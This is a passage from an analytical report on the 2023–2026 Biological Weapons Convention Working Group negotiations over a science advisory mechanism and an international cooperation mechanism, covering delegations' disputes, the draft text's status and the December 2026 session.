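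During 2026 delegations often avoided the problem by giving a task to someone else. Under the August text, the Review Group chooses the chair and vice-chairs from its own members, and "states parties" approve extra topics. The paragraph on replacing committee members leaves the choice to an informal meeting, and Russia objected to its bracketed reference to the annual meeting. These solutions let the drafting move forward, but they give the Review Group more to do in its four days and leave the mechanism without an obvious place to take an unexpected problem between Review Conferences.

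### Yearly or five-yearly reports

The same disagreement lay behind the argument about reports on the afternoon of 18 August, which the United Nations transcript covers in full. One paragraph required the Reporting Committee to prepare an annual report for states parties, with the words "for consideration by the Review Conference" in brackets. Meyer asked whether he could remove the brackets, heard no objection and declared the matter decided. South Korea, France and Panama then turned out to have misunderstood what they were accepting. The United Kingdom apologized for not having objected in time.

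Russia argued that the next paragraph, on a consolidated report in the year before each Review Conference, was now unnecessary. The United States agreed that it overlapped with the previous paragraph but wanted to rewrite it instead of deleting it, so that the committee would report annually to the Meeting of States Parties. France and Germany supported this. Cuba and Iran rejected the reference to the annual meeting, and Meyer complained that the proposal brought back a subject he had set aside.

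The main argument for yearly reports was that scientific advice goes out of date. The United Kingdom said that a mechanism that "saves up five annual reports for a review conference" would seriously undermine the value of its advice. Panama pointed out that nobody expected the proposed cooperation mechanism to wait five years before approving projects. Singapore also asked for annual reporting. In 2025, the International Science Council had called for timely advice to all states parties, whatever their own scientific resources. Countries without a large scientific service to follow AI for them would depend much more on the mechanism's reports.

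Russia replied that Article XII assigns the review of science to the Review Conference, and that the article had not changed. It also saw no need to burden the committee with extra reports. The legal argument is weaker than it sounds, because Article XII does not stop governments from discussing science in other years, as they have done since 2012. Russia's own 2016 proposal, in the copy that UNODA (2021) hosts, linked the advisers' reports to Article XII but did not specify which body of states parties would receive them.

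Niger suggested combining the two ideas, with annual reports followed by a consolidated one the year before the conference. The discussion ended without agreement after about half an hour, and Meyer put the disputed words back in brackets.

The next day, a small group coordinated by Pakistan reached a compromise close to what Niger had suggested. The Review Group would report to states parties every year, and the Review Conference would receive a five-year compilation to consider. The mechanism as a whole would report "through the Review Group consistent with its terms of reference", a route Iran had asked for. Delegations provisionally agreed on all three paragraphs involved.

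The compromise gives governments new advice each year, but sends it through the larger and more political of the two bodies. If the Review Group still meets early in the year and the committee finishes in the autumn, the committee's findings might also be delayed several months until the group's next meeting, unless the group can approve them in writing.

The agreed wording also refers to "states parties", not to their annual meeting. Meyer had told Iran on 17 August that the draft names the Meeting of States Parties wherever it means that meeting. A warning issued in 2028 about AI design tools could therefore reach every member government that year, and any of them could tighten its own rules in response. But the first meeting certain to consider the warning would be the Review Conference of 2032.

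## The negotiations from 2023 to 2026 and the tie to a cooperation mechanism

States parties are unlikely to adopt the advisory mechanism without the cooperation mechanism. The link is political, since the 2022 decision covered the two in separate paragraphs and made neither depend on the other. Guthrie (2025), in *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group*, notes that the link developed over the years and that progress on each mechanism now relies on progress on the other. Governments that worry most about weapons tend to stress scientific advice, while many developing countries care more about help with laboratories and training. Either side can block the mechanism the other wants, and would lose its best leverage by agreeing to that mechanism first.

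### What the cooperation mechanism would do

Under Article X, states parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" in peaceful biology, which Guthrie describes as part of a bargain. Countries give up biological weapons and accept controls on hostile uses of biology, and in return the controls must not hold back peaceful work. Many Non-Aligned states think the second half has been neglected. The main tool for it so far is a database, created in 2011, that matches requests for help with offers. A number of delegations consider it underused.

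Security is another reason for this help, because a country that can detect and contain natural outbreaks is also better prepared for a deliberate one.

The planned structure of the cooperation mechanism closely resembles that of the advisory mechanism. The names are easy to confuse because the Advisory Group belongs to the cooperation mechanism.

| | Advisory mechanism | Cooperation mechanism |
|---|---|---|
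| Body open to every state party | Review Group | Advisory Group |
| Smaller body | Reporting Committee, up to 25 members | Steering Group, up to 20 states |
| Who sits on the smaller body | Experts serving as individuals | Government representatives |
| What the smaller body does | Writes findings and recommendations | Manages the yearly programme of activities |
| Main source of money | Compulsory contributions | A voluntary trust fund |

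States disagreed over whether contributions to the fund should be compulsory or voluntary. Supporters of compulsory contributions wanted predictable income and a sense that the mechanism belonged to everyone. Others objected that developing countries would then be paying towards their own assistance. In December 2025 Canada and Sweden said they had instructions to accept only a voluntary fund, while South Africa said its financial rules made voluntary payments difficult. The August 2026 draft relies on voluntary contributions, which India described as a concession made to reach consensus.

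Guthrie would judge the mechanism's success by whether it attracts money that donors would not have given anyway. If it only redirects existing aid, he argues, creating it will have been "a paper exercise". He was struck by how rarely delegates raised this question.

The dispute over trade is older and harder to resolve. Some importing countries argue that economic sanctions, which they call unilateral coercive measures, and refusals of export licences for peaceful goods are contrary to Article X. Exporting countries want to keep the right to decide whether a sale might contribute to a weapon. Both sides have a case, since the same fermenter can produce a vaccine or anthrax. Every Review Conference spends considerable time on the subject, according to CBW Events, and no text has ever satisfied all countries.

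Because the mechanisms have to pass together, delegations have come to expect the text to treat them equally. In August 2025 Ambassador Meyer suggested that the president of the Review Conference select the members of both smaller bodies. A year later, delegations reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions would match. The parallel is limited, because choosing 20 governments is a different task from choosing 25 scientists. The parallel also leads delegations to repeat some arguments. For example, the question of what the annual Meeting of States Parties may decide came up again in discussions of the Advisory Group's powers.

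### From the first papers to the collapse of December 2024

The Working Group spent its first session, in March 2023, on organization. It adopted a schedule that set aside days for the cooperation and advisory mechanisms only in 2023 and 2024, which Guthrie (2024) took as a sign that states expected to settle the basic details by then. The first substantive session ran from 7 to 18 August 2023 (Guthrie, 2023). Governments submitted thirteen papers on cooperation. Speakers on the advisory mechanism referred most often to papers from the United Kingdom, Russia and Iran. The December 2023 session moved on to confidence-building and verification.

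"Friends of the Chair", delegates whom the chair asks to look for common ground on one subject, did much of the drafting. Those for science came from Panama, Uganda and South Korea, and those for cooperation from Canada and the Philippines. During 2024 many delegations came to support holding a special conference in 2025 to adopt both mechanisms without waiting for the Working Group to finish the rest of its mandate. Meyer, who had taken over as chair that year from another Brazilian ambassador, Flávio Damico, circulated a draft decision on 8 December 2024.

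The science and technology mechanism seemed nearly ready. Guthrie (2024), in *Discussion of the S&T mechanism and ongoing bilateral consultations*, reports that the plenary debate on it lasted just over an hour and that delegations considered it more mature than the cooperation mechanism. Iran warned, however, that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed."

Closed-door talks on Thursday 12 December, the day before the session ended, were expected to run late into the night but stopped abruptly. Guthrie (2024), in *Approaching the endgame, but an abrupt halt to consultations*, attributes this to a position taken by Russia, though he calls some of the details sketchy. The UNODA yearbook confirms that one state party objected to the special conference but does not name the state. Delegations customarily do not say in plenary which state objected in informal talks.

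The next day's events support Guthrie's account. *Fifth Session closure* (Guthrie, 2024) reports that Belgium asked the objecting state to identify itself and repeat its objection. Meyer closed the meeting without hearing another speaker, and Russia said afterwards that it had raised its nameplate before the gavel came down.

The dispute was over paragraph 16 of the 2022 decision, which covers the Working Group's final report. Russia raised the question of whether this paragraph also governs the two mechanisms. If it does, they must wait for the whole report. In an angry speech on 13 December, Meyer complained that "now we are told to wait" and to finish every agenda item first. He said that after such a delay the mechanisms would at best "be born old". Ambassador Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who had presided over the 2022 conference, also disagreed with Russia's reading. The session ended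 without even a procedural report.

Russia's motives are less certain than its role. Three days later, its head of delegation, Konstantin Vorontsov, addressed the Meeting of States Parties and did not mention the halted talks (Vorontsov, 2024, *Statement by Konstantin Vorontsov*). He endorsed a scientific advisory committee and more work on Article X, and insisted that the convention would work much better with a legally binding protocol covering all its articles, including verification. A government with those aims has a reason to stop the two most popular measures from going ahead separately, because other states would have less reason to negotiate on verification once they had those measures. Guthrie takes the harsher view that Russia seemed to be using procedural objections to prevent discussion of substance.

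Thirty-nine states, most of them European, submitted a paper setting out the opposite reading of the mandate. The United Kingdom, speaking also for the United States, acknowledged that a majority of states parties could call a special conference. By custom, though, the conference would still have needed consensus to adopt anything. The rules allow a vote, but one would be unprecedented under the convention, and most governments are wary of a practice that might one day leave them in the minority. By August 2025, Guthrie thought the last useful chance to call a special conference had probably come.

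### One draft for everything

The mechanisms therefore went back into the full package, as Iran had demanded. Meyer stayed on as chair and drafted the text in stages. He circulated a list of elements in May 2025 and, on 28 July, a "rolling text" that covered other measures but not the mechanisms. The BWC Working Group draft of 1 October included both.

By the session of 8 to 12 December 2025, he had cut this to 29 pages. Annex I contained measures under the seven headings of the mandate, Annex II the cooperation mechanism, and Annex III the advisory mechanism. Some delegates complained that he had removed passages they favoured.

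The group read the draft paragraph by paragraph. It reached page 8 by the end of the second day but covered only about another page and a half on the third. To speed things up, the chair followed a suggestion from Canada and dropped any amendment that no other delegation supported. Meyer said that consensus in the group did not amount to a veto.

Russia spoke more often than anyone else. Guthrie could not tell whether it wanted a better text or was trying to use up the negotiating time. He was more critical of Iran, which repeatedly reintroduced positions that nobody else had supported in earlier sessions.

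When the session closed, the group had agreed on about half the draft and had just reached page 21, in the annex on cooperation. The formal reading had not reached the advisory mechanism because its annex came after the one on cooperation, although the advisory proposal was better developed and less contentious.

The annual Meeting of States Parties the following week closed on the day it opened because Russia objected, for the third year running, to the arrangements for observers. Meyer used the vacant room for more informal talks.

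### What 93.5 per cent agreement means

Since December 2025, coloured highlighting has shown the status of each passage. Delegations have provisionally agreed the green text in a formal session, but have agreed the yellow text only in informal talks. Unhighlighted text is still open.

At the start of the February 2026 session, roughly 60 per cent of the draft was green or yellow. By the end, the share was 75 per cent, according to CBW Events, and Meyer warned that what remained "may be the most difficult parts". Monthly informal meetings added more yellow text before August. At the end of the August session, the Implementation Support Unit put the green and yellow share at 93.5 per cent.

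The rise is real progress and shows that most of the drafting is done, but the percentage does not measure how serious the remaining disagreements are. The December 2025 version was 33 pages long, so 6.5 per cent of it is only about two pages, and those pages could include the disputed words "by consensus". Meyer also announced a figure of 98.2 per cent, which counted bracketed text that is by definition not agreed.

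Delegations can also object to yellow text in plenary. On 17 August Meyer expected to turn it green quickly, but a delegation objected to the first yellow paragraph, and others followed. He asked what the point was of sending delegates to informal consultations if they could not accept the same words in plenary. Even green text is not binding until the group adopts the whole report.

### Who held back what in August 2026

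On 18 August Russia withheld its agreement from several yellow paragraphs on the advisory mechanism, which covered its chair and vice-chairs, the topics of the Review Group and a list of up to ten replacement experts. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia said it would agree to them once the yellow text in paragraph 16 of Annex I turned green.

This paragraph 16, which is different from the one in the 2022 decision, covers the measures that a future working group on compliance and verification could consider. The chair's text repeated a phrase from 2022, "possible legally-binding measures". In February some delegations had replied that a verification system had to be legally binding to be effective. Others thought that a binding core could be combined with voluntary measures. This disagreement goes back to the failed protocol of 2001 and is separate from practical questions about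 the advisory mechanism, such as how to replace a scientist who falls ill.

Russia reasonably asked why another delegation could refuse to release paragraph 16, which delegations had also agreed informally, while Russia was expected to release everything else. It did not name that delegation, but the United States had raised questions about the words "legally-binding" the day before. Meyer answered that only Russia was holding back the science paragraphs.

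On the afternoon of 19 August, the Dutch delegate leading the small-group talks on verification reported no solution on paragraph 16, according to United Nations records. By 21 August, most of the science paragraphs that Russia had held back were green anyway, apart from a few disputed words. Delegations had also agreed on most of what the verification group would discuss, though CBW Events did not report a settlement on its legal nature. Russia evidently applied its condition less strictly than it had stated it, at least to paragraphs that did not touch on consensus.

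Iran's objections came mostly from its view that every part of the mandate deserves equal treatment. It wanted the Advisory Group in the cooperation mechanism to be required to report on how to strengthen work under Article X. The United Nations transcript of the closing meeting shows that the United States asked for "may" and Iran for "will", while the text on the screen used "should". The difference matters to a country under sanctions because a compulsory report would give it a regular chance to record obstacles to trade.

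On 19 August, Iran also offered to drop its demand that the advisory mechanism report "through the Review Group", although CBW Events' account of that day still includes the phrase in the agreed text.

India and Norway led the talks on sanctions and export controls. India proposed using the Advisory Group as a forum where states could discuss opportunities and obstacles, share experience and submit voluntary national reports. Delegations did not agree on the whole proposal. On the last day, however, they accepted a paragraph on transfer restrictions after the facilitators rewrote it to recall what earlier Review Conferences had said. The earlier wording does not resolve the dispute, but it may be enough for a consensus report.

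The United States objected to the wording on geography and gender, and also opposed letting donors that are not states parties pay into the cooperation fund. Excluding these donors would mainly affect the European Union. Everyone else who spoke in plenary on 18 August wanted a wider pool of donors.

According to South Africa's later summary, one delegation in the small group argued that the fund belongs to states parties and should accept money only from those bound by the convention. That restriction could reduce the fund's income. The Netherlands said it was unlikely to make a national contribution instead if the EU could not contribute. A fund with fewer donors would also give developing countries less reason to support the package.

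Guthrie thought the American position on donors appeared to reflect a change of national policy. The United States had also changed its position on the Tianjin guidelines, a set of principles for scientists' codes of conduct. It supported endorsing them in 2022, but in August 2026 it proposed deleting the sentence that mentioned them.

Smaller states used the same tactics. When Meyer tried to add a sentence encouraging states parties to contribute to the fund, Niger refused until the group had dealt with other donors. "So far, thanks to Niger, we have no contributions," he said. Guthrie wrote in February that just a few delegations were holding up progress, and he usually names Russia and Iran as having a record of blocking. The August record only partly supports this, because the United States had also become an obstacle by then.

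### Bencini's warning and the Geneva Protocol

On 21 August, his last working day in Geneva, Bencini said he was optimistic about an agreement in December and praised the "huge progress" since 2022, but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". He thought states would then be back where they were in 2021, because they would not repeat the four-year effort. Bencini has a personal stake in the process, which he helped to create, but Guthrie reached a similar conclusion, writing that many governments would not want to spend another four years on talks that might produce nothing.

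Guthrie also heard individual delegates wonder whether another forum might work better, and suggested the 1925 Geneva Protocol as the obvious choice. The Protocol bans the use of biological weapons, so it could accommodate investigations of alleged attacks and the scientific advice they require. It has no equivalent of Article X, so nobody would have to balance two mechanisms against each other.

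That would suit governments that want only scientific advice, but those that have waited for a cooperation mechanism would gain little and have no obvious reason to agree. Advice on investigating attacks would also be narrower than the advisory mechanism's planned work, which includes spotting risks long before anyone uses a weapon. The idea has so far been discussed only informally, and no delegation has formally proposed it.

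### The December 2026 session and the steps to 2027

The Working Group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 with a video message from UN Secretary-General António Guterres. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that he said the convention still lacks a permanent body to assess science, a dedicated mechanism for cooperation and a way to verify compliance. He also said that AI and biotechnology were making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* covered the message the same day. Neither report mentioned progress on the disputed text.

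The group has until 11 December to adopt its final report. The Meeting of States Parties, scheduled for 14 to 16 December, is due to set the dates of the 2027 Review Conference. Russia's objections have limited that annual meeting to formalities since 2023, but it has still set the calendar each time.

Even if the group adopts the report, Guthrie expects delegations to reopen parts of the text before the Review Conference decides on the mechanisms. Governments would also have to fund the first phase of strengthening the convention, including the verification group, at a cost he estimates at two to three times the current budget. Many finance ministries apply a zero-growth rule to the budgets of international bodies, so in August 2025 he advised delegations to start preparing their ministries for the request.

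If the group fails to adopt a report, its mandate runs out. Governments could still bring the draft to the Review Conference, but none of them would have to stand by the wording they had provisionally accepted.
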